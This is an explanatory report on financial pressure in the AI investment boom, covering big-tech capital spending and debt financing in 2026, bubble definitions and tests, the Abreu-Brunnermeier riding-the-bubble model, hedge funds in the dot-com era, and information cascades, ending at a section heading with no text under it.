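# Investor risk-taking in the AI boom: why firms and funds feel pressure to commit, and what happens if the boom fails

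## Who is committing money to AI, and who judges them

The AI boom is the surge of investment in artificial intelligence that began after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta and Microsoft, plan to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres and the computer chips inside them. Pension funds, fund managers, venture investors and lenders supply money to these companies and to younger ones. Ordinary businesses buy AI services, and the revenue from those services is supposed to pay for the investment.

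Nobody yet knows whether the spending on AI will earn back its cost, but many of the people who decide on it think staying out is the greater risk. Their reasons depend a good deal on whose money they handle, who judges them, and how soon that judgment comes.

### From a saver to a data centre

When a schoolteacher pays part of her salary into a pension fund, the fund holds the money for her and the other members, and its trustees decide how to invest it. The members, the employer and a regulator judge the trustees by whether the fund can pay the pensions it owes. Some of those payments are due decades from now, so a pension fund can in principle wait a long time for results. In practice, trustees usually hire outside managers and review them at much shorter intervals.

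Investors can buy equity or debt. Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, which entitles the holder to part of whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Debt is a loan, often a tradable bond, that pays agreed interest and then repays the sum lent. If an AI company succeeds, an equity holder can make many times the original stake, while a lender earns only the agreed interest and so has reason to think mostly about failure.

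Suppose the trustees give the dollar to a fund manager who picks shares. They judge the manager's performance against a market index, called the benchmark. If a few companies with large AI plans make up much of that index, a manager who owns none of them is making a sizeable bet against them. Index funds instead hold shares in proportion to each company's market value, so the teacher's dollar can end up in AI without anyone at the fund having formed a view on AI.

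The pension fund may put a small part of its money into a venture fund, which pools investors' money to buy stakes in young private companies. The partners who run the venture fund choose the companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. Outside investors supply most of the money and learn the true result only when the fund sells its stakes, for example through a public offering, in which a company sells shares to the general public and lists them on a stock exchange. That often takes ten years or so. The partners usually need to raise their next fund well before then, and until a sale they have little to show except the prices that other investors have recently paid for similar stakes.

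Venture investors fund AI developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers' founders and executives decide how to commit the money, and investors in the next funding round judge those decisions by offering a higher or lower price. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025.

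A developer needs enormous amounts of computing and rents much of it, so part of the teacher's dollar goes to a hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud companies that build most data centres) or a neocloud (a young company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out). A neocloud's executives decide how many chips to order. Its lenders put up much of the money, and they judge the business by whether its rental income can repay the loans with interest before the chips lose their value.

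Shareholders fund the hyperscalers' AI spending indirectly. When a fund manager buys an existing Alphabet share from another investor, Alphabet receives nothing. The company has paid for its data centres largely with cash from its advertising and cloud businesses. That cash ultimately belongs to the shareholders, including the teacher's pension fund, and the executives could return it through dividends or share buybacks. When they spend it on data centres instead, they are investing on the teacher's behalf, and she is very unlikely to notice.

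The money ultimately goes into physical assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reproduces remarks in which Alphabet's management said that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went into servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went into data centres, whose useful lives run from seven to 40 years. So a large part of the money has only a few years to earn its return.

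### What one quarter looks like from inside

Capital spending is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares.

From July to September 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and its capital spending was $51.4 billion, leaving free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, together well over four times the shortfall. It bought back no shares, though it had done so a year earlier.

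In the same three months Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion. The two results are compatible because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, as depreciation, instead of deducting it all from profit at the time of purchase. Alphabet's depreciation for the quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets. Even if spending stopped growing, depreciation would keep rising for years as the company charged its recent purchases against profit. Current profits therefore reflect only a small part of the boom's cost.

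Shareholders can react within hours, and their reactions are hard to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after these results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's fell roughly 7% after its own report, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. The falls were not necessarily a reaction to AI spending, because Alphabet had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, and growth in its search business had slowed from 17% to 12% in a single quarter. Microsoft had beaten forecasts and had spent less than analysts predicted. In February, when Alphabet announced that it might double its capital spending, its shares had dropped more than 6%, recovered, and settled 0.4% down, all in one evening (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*).

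### The size of the boom

The totals for capital spending are the most reliable because the companies publish them every quarter. The table uses Fitzgerald's compilation, and Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Chittum.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent, July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
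| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

The four companies' October plans for 2026 total $720–740 billion. They spent about $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald notes that this also equals 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of around $250 billion, so the 2026 plans are almost three times as large. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, by Gerut's figures, and its total for this year is about $200 billion. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate spending on AI.

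Meta's capital spending figures will also leave out the roughly $33 billion that other investors must find for two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta owns 20% of the projects, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will rent the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029.

Managers at several of the companies have told investors to expect a clear increase in spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be faster growth than Goldman Sachs forecast earlier in 2026. Wang and Chen report the Goldman forecast as $765 billion of AI-related capital spending in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, though Fitzgerald's and Goldman's figures do not cover the same companies.

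Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October, when outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Long-term commitments are harder to change than such plans, and they have grown even faster than spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to pay: $1.3 trillion for leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year before, and Meta for more than $800 billion. Alphabet's commitments extend past 2031, according to the company filing cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

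The $3 trillion gives only a rough idea of how much the five companies would still owe if they lost interest in AI next year. Each company reports its commitments differently, some of the leases last 30 years, and some of the orders have nothing to do with data centres. Part of the total will also be reported later as capital spending, so adding the two together would count the same money twice.

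Borrowing pays for a growing part of this spending. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In March, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that hyperscalers were funding a rising share of their spending with debt, chiefly bonds. In July, the Bank of England (2026) reported that hyperscalers had sold more bonds in six months than in all of 2025. It expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion for the full year, more than double the 2025 amount and around 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

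The schoolteacher is also exposed to the boom through bonds. Pension funds and insurers are natural buyers of highly rated bonds, and a fund that holds hyperscalers' bonds as well as their shares has lent money to these companies in addition to owning part of them.

Revenue is harder to assess, because what one AI company earns is often what another has just spent. Wang and Chen quote figures showing that Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres. These figures show that the spending is real but give little evidence of whether it is profitable, since Nvidia's income is largely other companies' capital spending.

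Cloud revenue is a better test, and it is growing fast. Chittum reports that Google Cloud's sales more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48%. But some of the customers are AI developers paying with money they raised from investors. Alphabet and Meta are also leading developers of AI models, but most of their income comes from advertising, and it is hard to tell how much of that is due to AI. Alphabet's total revenue now runs at about half a trillion dollars a year. Meta's management acknowledges that its newest models, called Muse, are expensive to run, and the company is counting on a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year to help make them profitable.

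### Three kinds of decision

The return on AI investment ultimately has to come from people and businesses that use AI and find it worth the price. Ordinary companies therefore matter as well as investors and builders, and the three groups face rather different choices.

Investors buy securities (shares, bonds or stakes in funds), usually with their clients' money. The clients judge them on their returns, often by comparison with what other investors earned. A holder of Alphabet shares can sell within seconds at the current market price, but a venture fund can't sell its stakes that easily.

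Technology executives commit shareholders' and lenders' money to buildings, chips and contracts for computing capacity. They cannot easily undo these commitments, and they have to order years before they know how much computing customers will want. Shareholders judge them every quarter. Customers judge them too, and may go to a rival if capacity runs short.

An ordinary company that adopts AI, such as an insurer or a chain of shops, may spend little on the software and a great deal on retraining staff and reorganizing their work. Its board and customers judge the outcome, usually without a market price to guide them, and it can take years to know whether the change was worth making.

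Any account of the pressure to commit to AI has to explain all three decisions, which may have different causes. A fund manager's fear of falling behind a benchmark cannot explain why an insurer buys a chatbot. Nor can a shortage of data centres explain why a pension fund buys shares at a high price.

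## What a bubble is, and why investors who see one may still buy

A bubble is a period in which prices stand well above fundamental value because buyers hope to sell to someone else. Fundamental value is the cash an owner can expect from an asset, discounted for time and risk. An investor who recognizes a bubble should not necessarily get out, and people who are still buying AI shares may not think the prices are fair.

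Discounting a payment means counting it for less because it comes later or may not come at all. If an asset's yearly payment grows at a steady rate forever, the asset is worth next year's payment divided by the difference between the return buyers require and the growth rate. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and buyers require a 10% return. The share is worth $100 if the payments grow by 5% a year, $167 if they grow by 7%, and $71 if they grow by 3%. Because the growth rate covers decades, nobody can tell at the time whether someone who pays $150 has joined a bubble or is just more hopeful than the seller.

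Buying an overpriced asset in the hope of reselling it can be reasonable. Wang and Chen split a price into fundamental value and a bubble component. In their account, sensible investors will hold the bubble component only if it grows, on average, as fast as the return they require. If buyers require 8% a year and see a one in ten chance each year that the bubble component vanishes, it must grow by 20% in every year it survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. These buyers know they paid too much, but they still earn a fair return on average as long as they can find someone to sell to.

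The economist Eugene Fama, known for arguing that markets are efficient, uses a stricter definition. In his Nobel lecture, he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" (quoted in Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018, *Bubbles for Fama*). By this definition, a price rise does not count as a bubble if nobody could have predicted its end.

### Three different failures

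People who call AI a bubble may mean that share prices will fall, that the data centres will never earn back their cost, or that the technology does not work. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Prices can fall without any bad news about the technology. If buyers of the $100 share start to require a 12% return instead of 10%, its value drops to $71, even though the expected payments haven't changed.

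Whether an investment earns back its cost depends on how long the equipment stays useful and who captures the benefit. In Wang and Chen's simplified test for AI infrastructure, each year's revenue has to cover the capital spending divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and a return on the capital. A $100 billion project with running costs of $10 billion a year and a 10% cost of capital needs $40 billion of revenue a year if the equipment stays useful for five years. If it stays useful for only three, the project needs about $53 billion a year, even if the chips still work perfectly. The owner can also lose money if competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the gain.

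The internet went through the first two failures but not the third. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) ranked shares on Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies list, by the ratio of price to sales. The most expensive fifth quadrupled over about two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of the year. The paper also cites an estimate by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson that, to justify prices at the peak, the average of several hundred internet companies would have had to grow faster than some of the fastest-growing companies in history, and shareholders would have had to accept a 0% return for decades.

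Telecom companies meanwhile borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable and laid far too much. Wang and Chen note that the cable eventually became useful, but that the financing and timing were often wrong. Search, online shopping and cloud computing still became central to the economy, and their profits now pay for much of the AI boom. So today's investors can't tell from evidence that AI is useful whether they will get their money back, and a crash in AI shares wouldn't show that AI had failed.

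### Can anyone tell in advance?

Greenwood and colleagues tested Fama's claim that nobody can identify bubbles beforehand. They searched American industries since 1928 for run-ups in which shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude mere recoveries from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups and counted how many led to a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% within a two-year period.

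A crash followed in 21 of the 40 cases. The odds of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points. The paper shows that these odds are higher than the industries' past volatility would explain.

Yet someone who bought after a doubling and held on did about as well, on average, as the market over the next two years. Some industries kept rising. Health-care shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained more than 65% a year on average for another three years. Where a crash did come, it usually came late. On average, prices peaked six months after the run-up first met the paper's definition, at a level 30% higher. If a share bought at that point rises 30% and then falls 40%, the buyer loses only 22%.

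So Fama is right about average returns after a large rise, but wrong that nothing can be predicted. Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups that ended in a crash more often came with rising volatility, heavy sales of new shares, accelerating prices, and new companies outperforming old ones. Several of these features help forecast low returns as well as crashes. Heavy trading does not, because it also accompanies run-ups that don't end in a crash.

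Forty cases is a small sample, and not all of them are independent. Four are industries that rose together in the late 1990s, and several others belong to the boom of 1929. *Bubbles for Fama* adjusts its statistics for this and finds a similar pattern in foreign markets between 1985 and 2014. Richardson (2018), who also made the internet estimate, questioned the sample size in *Discussion of “Bubbles for Fama”* and asked whether the run-ups were really bubbles and the falls really crashes. The second question matters because a price can rise and fall sharply without departing from fundamental value.

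*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, presents a model, summarized by Wang and Chen, of how stock prices can surge and then fall as a new technology spreads. At first nobody knows how productive the technology will be, and investors learn as results come in. While only a few companies use it, disappointing results would barely affect an investor who owns a little of everything. Investors therefore require little extra return for bearing the risk, and prices can surge on good news. As the technology spreads, the whole economy comes to depend on how well it performs. Owning a little of everything no longer protects investors from that risk, so they require a higher return, and prices fall.

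With payments growing at 5%, the $5 share is worth $167 to buyers who require an 8% return and $100 to buyers who require 10%. That 40% fall would count as a crash in Greenwood and colleagues' data, and it happens because the technology has caught on. The price is right at each date given what people know, so there is no bubble as defined here and no easy profit from selling early. Heavy share sales help to predict low returns, which is some evidence against this as a full explanation of past booms. It doesn't rule the explanation out, since investors may knowingly have accepted low returns.

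### The dispute over AI

In *Is There an AI Bubble?* (May 2026), Sarkar and Wells applied a statistical test to the share prices of 12 large technology and chip companies. They predict each day's price by multiplying the previous day's price by a coefficient. If the coefficient is 1, the price wanders without direction, but if it is above 1, each rise tends to make the next one larger and growth becomes explosive. They repeat the estimate as each day's data comes in. By their rule, a bubble begins when the test statistic stays above a threshold for two months, and ends when it stays below a second threshold for one month.

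Sarkar and Wells improve on an older version of the test, which assumes that the size of price swings stays constant. AI shares have had both volatile and calm periods, so the older test can misclassify a volatile period as explosive growth. It marks 11 of the 12 companies as exuberant for 2022 to 2026. Sarkar and Wells mark six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Palantir, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron. The episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. Sarkar and Wells found no exuberance in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026.

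I would not lean heavily on these results.

The paper gives two different sets of dates for Nvidia's earlier episode, January to August 2024 and November 2023 to September 2024. Micron is the only company for which the 95% confidence interval of the coefficient is entirely above 1. The test also uses only prices, so a company whose profits were growing very fast could trigger it, a limit that Wang and Chen point out for this whole family of tests. Even when the test is right, it may be of little help to investors deciding what to do. It dates the Nasdaq bubble of the 1990s from April 1995 to September 2000. An investor who sold at the start would have missed almost five years of rising prices, and the end date is six months after the peak.

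Wang and Chen reviewed valuations, revenue, price patterns, investor sentiment and capital spending for each layer of the AI industry, but ran no tests of their own. They concluded that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centre projects. They think the leading chip and infrastructure companies are better supported by real revenues and margins.

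This is hard to reconcile with Sarkar and Wells, whose signals come largely from those better-supported companies, partly because their test needs a daily share price. A private developer or a half-built data centre has none, so nobody can run the test on the investments that worry Wang and Chen most.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, pays more attention to what people do. He looks for four signs of a bubble:

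- overvaluation, meaning high prices relative to fundamentals
- bubble beliefs, meaning that investors think prices are too high and expect them to rise further
- issuance, meaning that companies sell more of their own shares than they buy back
- inflows, meaning that new money pours into the market

Share issuance has influenced Lamont's verdict most. He argues in *Bubble Watch, Part 1* that executives nearly always say their shares are cheap, so it is better to watch what they do. A company has a reason to sell shares when it thinks they are overpriced and to buy them back when it thinks they are cheap. Lamont admits that the signal is imperfect, because companies issue shares for many other reasons.

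According to Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 3*, four of the five largest American companies had been buying back shares over the three years to November 2025. Lamont therefore saw three of his signs but not the fourth, and he said there was no bubble yet in an interview that Fortune (2026) published in February. He had also written in Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 4* that a huge wave of public offerings in 2026 would show that the bubble had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, just before the rocket company SpaceX went public, he was warning of a "season of chaos". In November he put the chance that American shares were already in an AI bubble at 70%, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*.

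Lamont's count of share sales explains the change. American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the 12 months to November 12, 2026, after buying back a net $69 billion in the previous 12 months. But $2.2 trillion of the total is SpaceX, which he counts at its full market value even though a company going public normally sells only a fraction of its shares. Without SpaceX, the total is $192 billion.

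Lamont puts net issuance at 3.1% of the value of the whole market, still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. That implies a market worth about $77 trillion, so the $192 billion of net issuance without SpaceX is only about 0.25% of it. The seven largest technology companies, often called the Magnificent Seven, issued a net $276 billion, so on these figures the rest of the market, excluding SpaceX, was still buying back more stock than it sold.

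Companies may be selling shares because they think the price is too high or because they need the money for data centres, and Lamont told Lichtenberg that it could be both. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the quarter when it sold new shares, so it had an obvious use for the money whatever it thought of the price. In June, Rebecca Patterson predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *SpaceX Goes Public + What IPOs Tell Us About Capital Markets* that new offerings and buybacks would almost cancel out, which was not far wrong if SpaceX is excluded.

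Lamont says the case is not a "slam dunk". He said he would be more confident after a successful public offering by Anthropic, or a wave of hundreds of smaller offerings, at perhaps five a week. Anthropic went public the day after the interview appeared, and its shares closed up 17%, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). His 70% estimate is one experienced person's judgment, not a model's output, and it leaves a 30% chance that there is no bubble.

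### Why someone who sees a bubble may stay in

Investors with bubble beliefs think the market is overvalued but expect it to keep rising. These beliefs are common, although they seem contradictory. In October 2024, a large majority of individual investors in a long-running Yale survey thought the American market was overvalued, and a large majority also thought it would keep rising. Acadian's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* compares this with April 2000, when investors held a similar pair of beliefs. In another survey in October 2025, 67% of individual investors called the market overvalued.

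Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, built a model in which rational, well-informed professionals believe both that a share is overpriced and that its price will keep rising for now, and invest accordingly. In the model, a technology makes the share price grow faster than interest on cash. The growth is justified at first. Then, at a moment nobody observes, fundamental value stops keeping up, but the price keeps rising because enthusiasts believe the growth will last forever.

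The professionals discover the overpricing one after another, say over 12 months. An investor who finds out on June 1 knows that the overpricing began within the past year, but she can't tell whether she is the first to notice or the last. If she is early, most of the others have yet to find out and the price may still rise a lot, but if she is late, the others may be about to sell.

A professional investor who sees a bubble can't end it by selling, because she has limited money and enthusiasts will buy her shares. The price drops only when a large enough fraction of the professionals have sold, say half, and then it falls straight to fundamental value. Investors who sell just before the drop do best. Those who sell very early make a modest profit but miss the later gains, and those who stay too long lose all their gains from the bubble. In this example only half can sell in time, so the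 other half will lose those gains however clever they are.

Abreu and Brunnermeier argue that such a bubble can form because investors don't all know what the others know. Economists used to think it impossible. They reasoned that if everyone knew the bubble would end by a certain date, everyone would sell the day before, so it would end a day earlier, and so on back to the present. In the example, enough professionals to break the price have noticed the overpricing after six months. But it takes 12 months before enough of them know that enough of them have noticed, and 18 months for the next step. Investors therefore never have a commonly known end date from which to reason backward.

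So each investor weighs the gain from staying a little longer against the risk of a burst. They hold as long as the price's growth in excess of cash is greater than the expected loss from a burst, which is the chance of a burst per unit of time multiplied by the overpriced share of the price.

Some invented numbers show how the rule works. A share costs $100, its fundamental value is $70, and the price rises by 2% a month. For simplicity, cash earns no interest and fundamental value stays at $70. If the investor stays for another month and the bubble lasts, she gains $2, and if it bursts she loses $30. Staying pays on average if the chance of a burst that month is below 2 in 32, or about 6%. As the price climbs, the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain:

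| Price | Gain if the bubble lasts another month | Loss if it bursts | Sell if the monthly chance of a burst is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 | $1.60 | $10 | 13.8% |
| $100 | $2.00 | $30 | 6.3% |
| $140 | $2.80 | $70 | 3.8% |
| $200 | $4.00 | $130 | 3.0% |

Now suppose she puts the chance of a burst at 3% every month. By the rule, she should hold until the price reaches about $200, which takes 35 months. The chance that the bubble lasts that long is 0.97^35, or about 34%. She therefore has a 34% chance of getting $200 and a 66% chance of getting $70, for an average of about $115. Selling today would get her $100, so holding is better on average, even though it loses money about two times in three.

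Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that investors care only about their average return. An investor who dislikes risk would sell sooner, while a manager who loses clients when returns fall behind those of rivals might sell later.

In the full model, the chance of a burst depends on what the other professionals do. Each waits the same length of time after noticing the overpricing, because each expects the others to wait. The bubble grows larger when the professionals notice the overpricing further apart in time, when it takes more sellers to burst it, and when the price is growing faster. If their opinions differ enough, the professionals never burst the bubble, and it lasts until it reaches some outside limit.

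News can have a much larger effect than its content justifies, because it gives investors a moment to sell together. If too few sell, the bubble grows stronger, because the sellers learn that its end is not yet near and buy back in. A sharp fall in price can likewise lead to either a crash or a rebound. In November 2026 fund managers made their largest one-month cut in technology holdings since June 2006, according to a Bank of America survey that Lichtenberg cites. That could be the start of investors selling together, but on balance the managers still held more technology than their benchmarks.

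The model assumes that professionals know the price is too high, which is its weakest point when applied to AI. Real professionals disagree about whether it is, and the limits of current tests give them good reason to. Abreu and Brunnermeier think this kind of disagreement would make bubbles last even longer. The model also relies on enthusiasts who will buy at the inflated price, without explaining where they come from. It shows that staying in can be rational, but not that today's investors are staying in for that reason.

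### Hedge funds in the dot-com bubble

Hedge funds should be the investors most likely to behave like the professionals in the model. These private funds for institutions and wealthy people can bet against shares as well as own them. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly lists of American shareholdings that large investors must file with the regulator. They chose the managers from sources published before 1998, to avoid picking only those who later did well. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest price-to-sales ratios.

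The managers invested in the bubble rather than betting against it. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these stocks made up 31% of the managers' stock portfolios, compared with 21% of the whole market. The gap had been widest in September 1999, after the managers raised their holdings from 16% to 29% of their portfolios in a single quarter, while the stocks' share of the market rose only from 14% to 17%. Over the next five months, the stocks almost doubled in price.

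The filings leave out bets against shares, so a fund that reported owning technology stocks might also have hedged them. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology stocks and of the market. They found that the funds had used such bets mainly to reduce their exposure to the overall market. Even the few funds that specialized in betting against shares did not target technology in particular until after July 1999.

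The managers also seem to have timed their sales of individual stocks well. One quarter before a typical technology stock peaked, they held 0.54% of its shares. By the end of the peak quarter they held 0.40%, and they kept selling. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter beat similar stocks by about 4.5% in the following quarter. They had no such success with other stocks, which suggests that they understood something about this bubble in particular. But the data cover only 12 quarters, so luck is hard to rule out.

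Two famous managers show how hard the timing was. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet stocks and sold nearly all his technology holdings in 1999. His clients withdrew about a quarter of one fund's assets in the last three months of that year, and he announced its liquidation in March 2000, just as technology prices began to fall. Soros Fund Management bet on a collapse too early, in 1999, then raised its technology holdings from under 20% to about 60% of its share portfolio in the third quarter. It profited from the final rise and was still heavily invested when prices fell. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000.

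These results fit Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, but Brunnermeier and Nagel call their own work mainly descriptive. The funds held only about 0.3% of American shares, too little to say whether they moved prices. Five managers accounted for about 60% of the holdings at the start, so good results at a few large firms could hide poor results at many smaller ones. A fund can also beat similar stocks and still lose money, for example by falling 40% while its benchmark falls 45%.

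The study has the least information about investors who failed to get out. Managers with less than $100 million in American shares did not have to file, so one who lost heavily enough could disappear from the data. The filings also don't identify who bought the shares that the hedge funds sold. And because the sample contains only professionals chosen for their sophistication, its results don't show how likely an ordinary investor, or even an ordinary fund manager, is to ride a bubble and leave in time.

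## Copying others because they may know more

Abreu and Brunnermeier's model assumes enthusiasm, and one possible source of it is seeing other people buy. A company that sees its rivals spending billions on AI may infer that they have investigated and found good reason to spend. This inference can be sensible for each company and still lead all of them to make the same mistake.

Herding means doing what others do because they are doing it. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) count an investor as herding if learning that others stayed out stops her from making an investment she would otherwise have made, or if learning that others invested leads her to make one she would otherwise have avoided.

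People who react alike to the same news are not herding in this sense. If interest rates jump and thousands of investors sell shares, each may have decided alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from real herding, because trading records don't show why people traded. AI spending is hard to interpret for the same reason. In October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all had higher spending plans for 2026 than they'd had in January. They might have been watching one another, or each might have had more orders from its own customers.

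People may copy others who might know something they don't. Fund managers may also copy to protect their reputations, and company managers may copy to keep up with fashion.

### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, one person after another sensibly ignores their own evidence and copies those who decided before them. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently.

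In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Shared information gives A a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that tip from the first person's choice. It cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the shared information and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people go to A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

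Bikhchandani and colleagues get the same result when neither option is more likely to be better at the start. Suppose insurers decide in turn whether to buy an AI system at a fixed price, and the system is equally likely to be good (worth the price) or bad. Each insurer runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. It can see which earlier insurers bought, but not how their trials went. If it then judges good and bad equally likely, it tosses a coin.

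Alder Insurance decides first and follows its trial, so if it buys, everyone can infer that the trial went well. Birch Insurance decides next, and buys if its own trial also went well. If Birch's trial went badly, the two results cancel out and Birch decides by tossing a coin.

Suppose both have bought, and Cedar Insurance, the next in line, has had a bad trial. Cedar can reason as follows:

- Alder's purchase makes the odds 2 to 1 that the system is good.
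- Birch's purchase is weaker evidence, because Birch may have tossed a coin. Birch would buy with probability 5/6 if the system is good (a 2/3 chance of a good trial, plus half of the 1/3 chance of a bad one). It would buy with probability 2/3 if the system is bad. Its purchase therefore multiplies the odds by 5/4, which makes them 5 to 2.
- Cedar's own bad trial halves the odds, to 5 to 4.

The odds still favour buying, so Cedar buys despite its bad trial. It would also have bought after a good trial, so later insurers learn nothing from its purchase. They face the same odds as Cedar did, so they all buy. Two refusals at the start would likewise make everyone else refuse. If Alder and Birch chose differently, their choices would cancel out and Cedar would rely on its own trial, as Alder did.

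The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the same numbers. Suppose the system is good. Alder and Birch both buy with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both refuse with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the other 2/9 of cases they split, and the next pair of insurers faces the same chances. The odds are therefore 5 to 2 that a cascade is right, so the group settles on the wrong choice with probability 2/7, or about 29%. The result is the same if the system is bad. There is a 95% chance that a cascade has begun after four decisions.

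An insurer that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the others helps very little. If 100 insurers pooled their trial results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the following results for more and less accurate trials:

| Accuracy of each private trial | Chance of error when deciding alone | Chance that the group settles on the wrong choice |
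| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 45% | 43% |
| 67% | 33% | 29% |
| 75% | 25% | 19% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Cedar acts sensibly in ignoring its trial, but everyone behind it then can't learn from the result. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality. He shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. Those few would then have to use their own information, and everyone after them could learn from it.

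### Why a small surprise can reverse a cascade

Even if a thousand insurers have bought the system, the only evidence behind their purchases is still what Alder and Birch revealed, so the odds remain 5 to 2. Suppose someone then publishes an unfavourable report, and such reports are right only 60% of the time, less often than any single insurer's trial. The report cuts the odds to 5 to 3. An insurer with a bad trial then faces odds of 5 to 6 and refuses. Insurers' decisions depend on their private trials again, and a few refusals in a row can lead the whole group to switch from buying to refusing.

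This fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment, or because a product works better when others use it too, conformity grows stronger with each new follower, whereas a cascade does not.

Fragility also makes wrong cascades easier to correct. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a group of 1,000 would end up in the right cascade if private signals were 75% accurate. The figure was 81% with no public information, 86% with an average of one public report over the whole sequence, and 98% with an average of ten.

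They cite 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village as a possible real case of a cascade. The share planting a new hybrid, which yielded three times as much as the old seed, rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3% because the villagers thought the hybrid tasted worse. A cascade could explain this pattern, but so could growers trying the hybrid without copying anyone and disliking the taste.

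### What changes when the price moves

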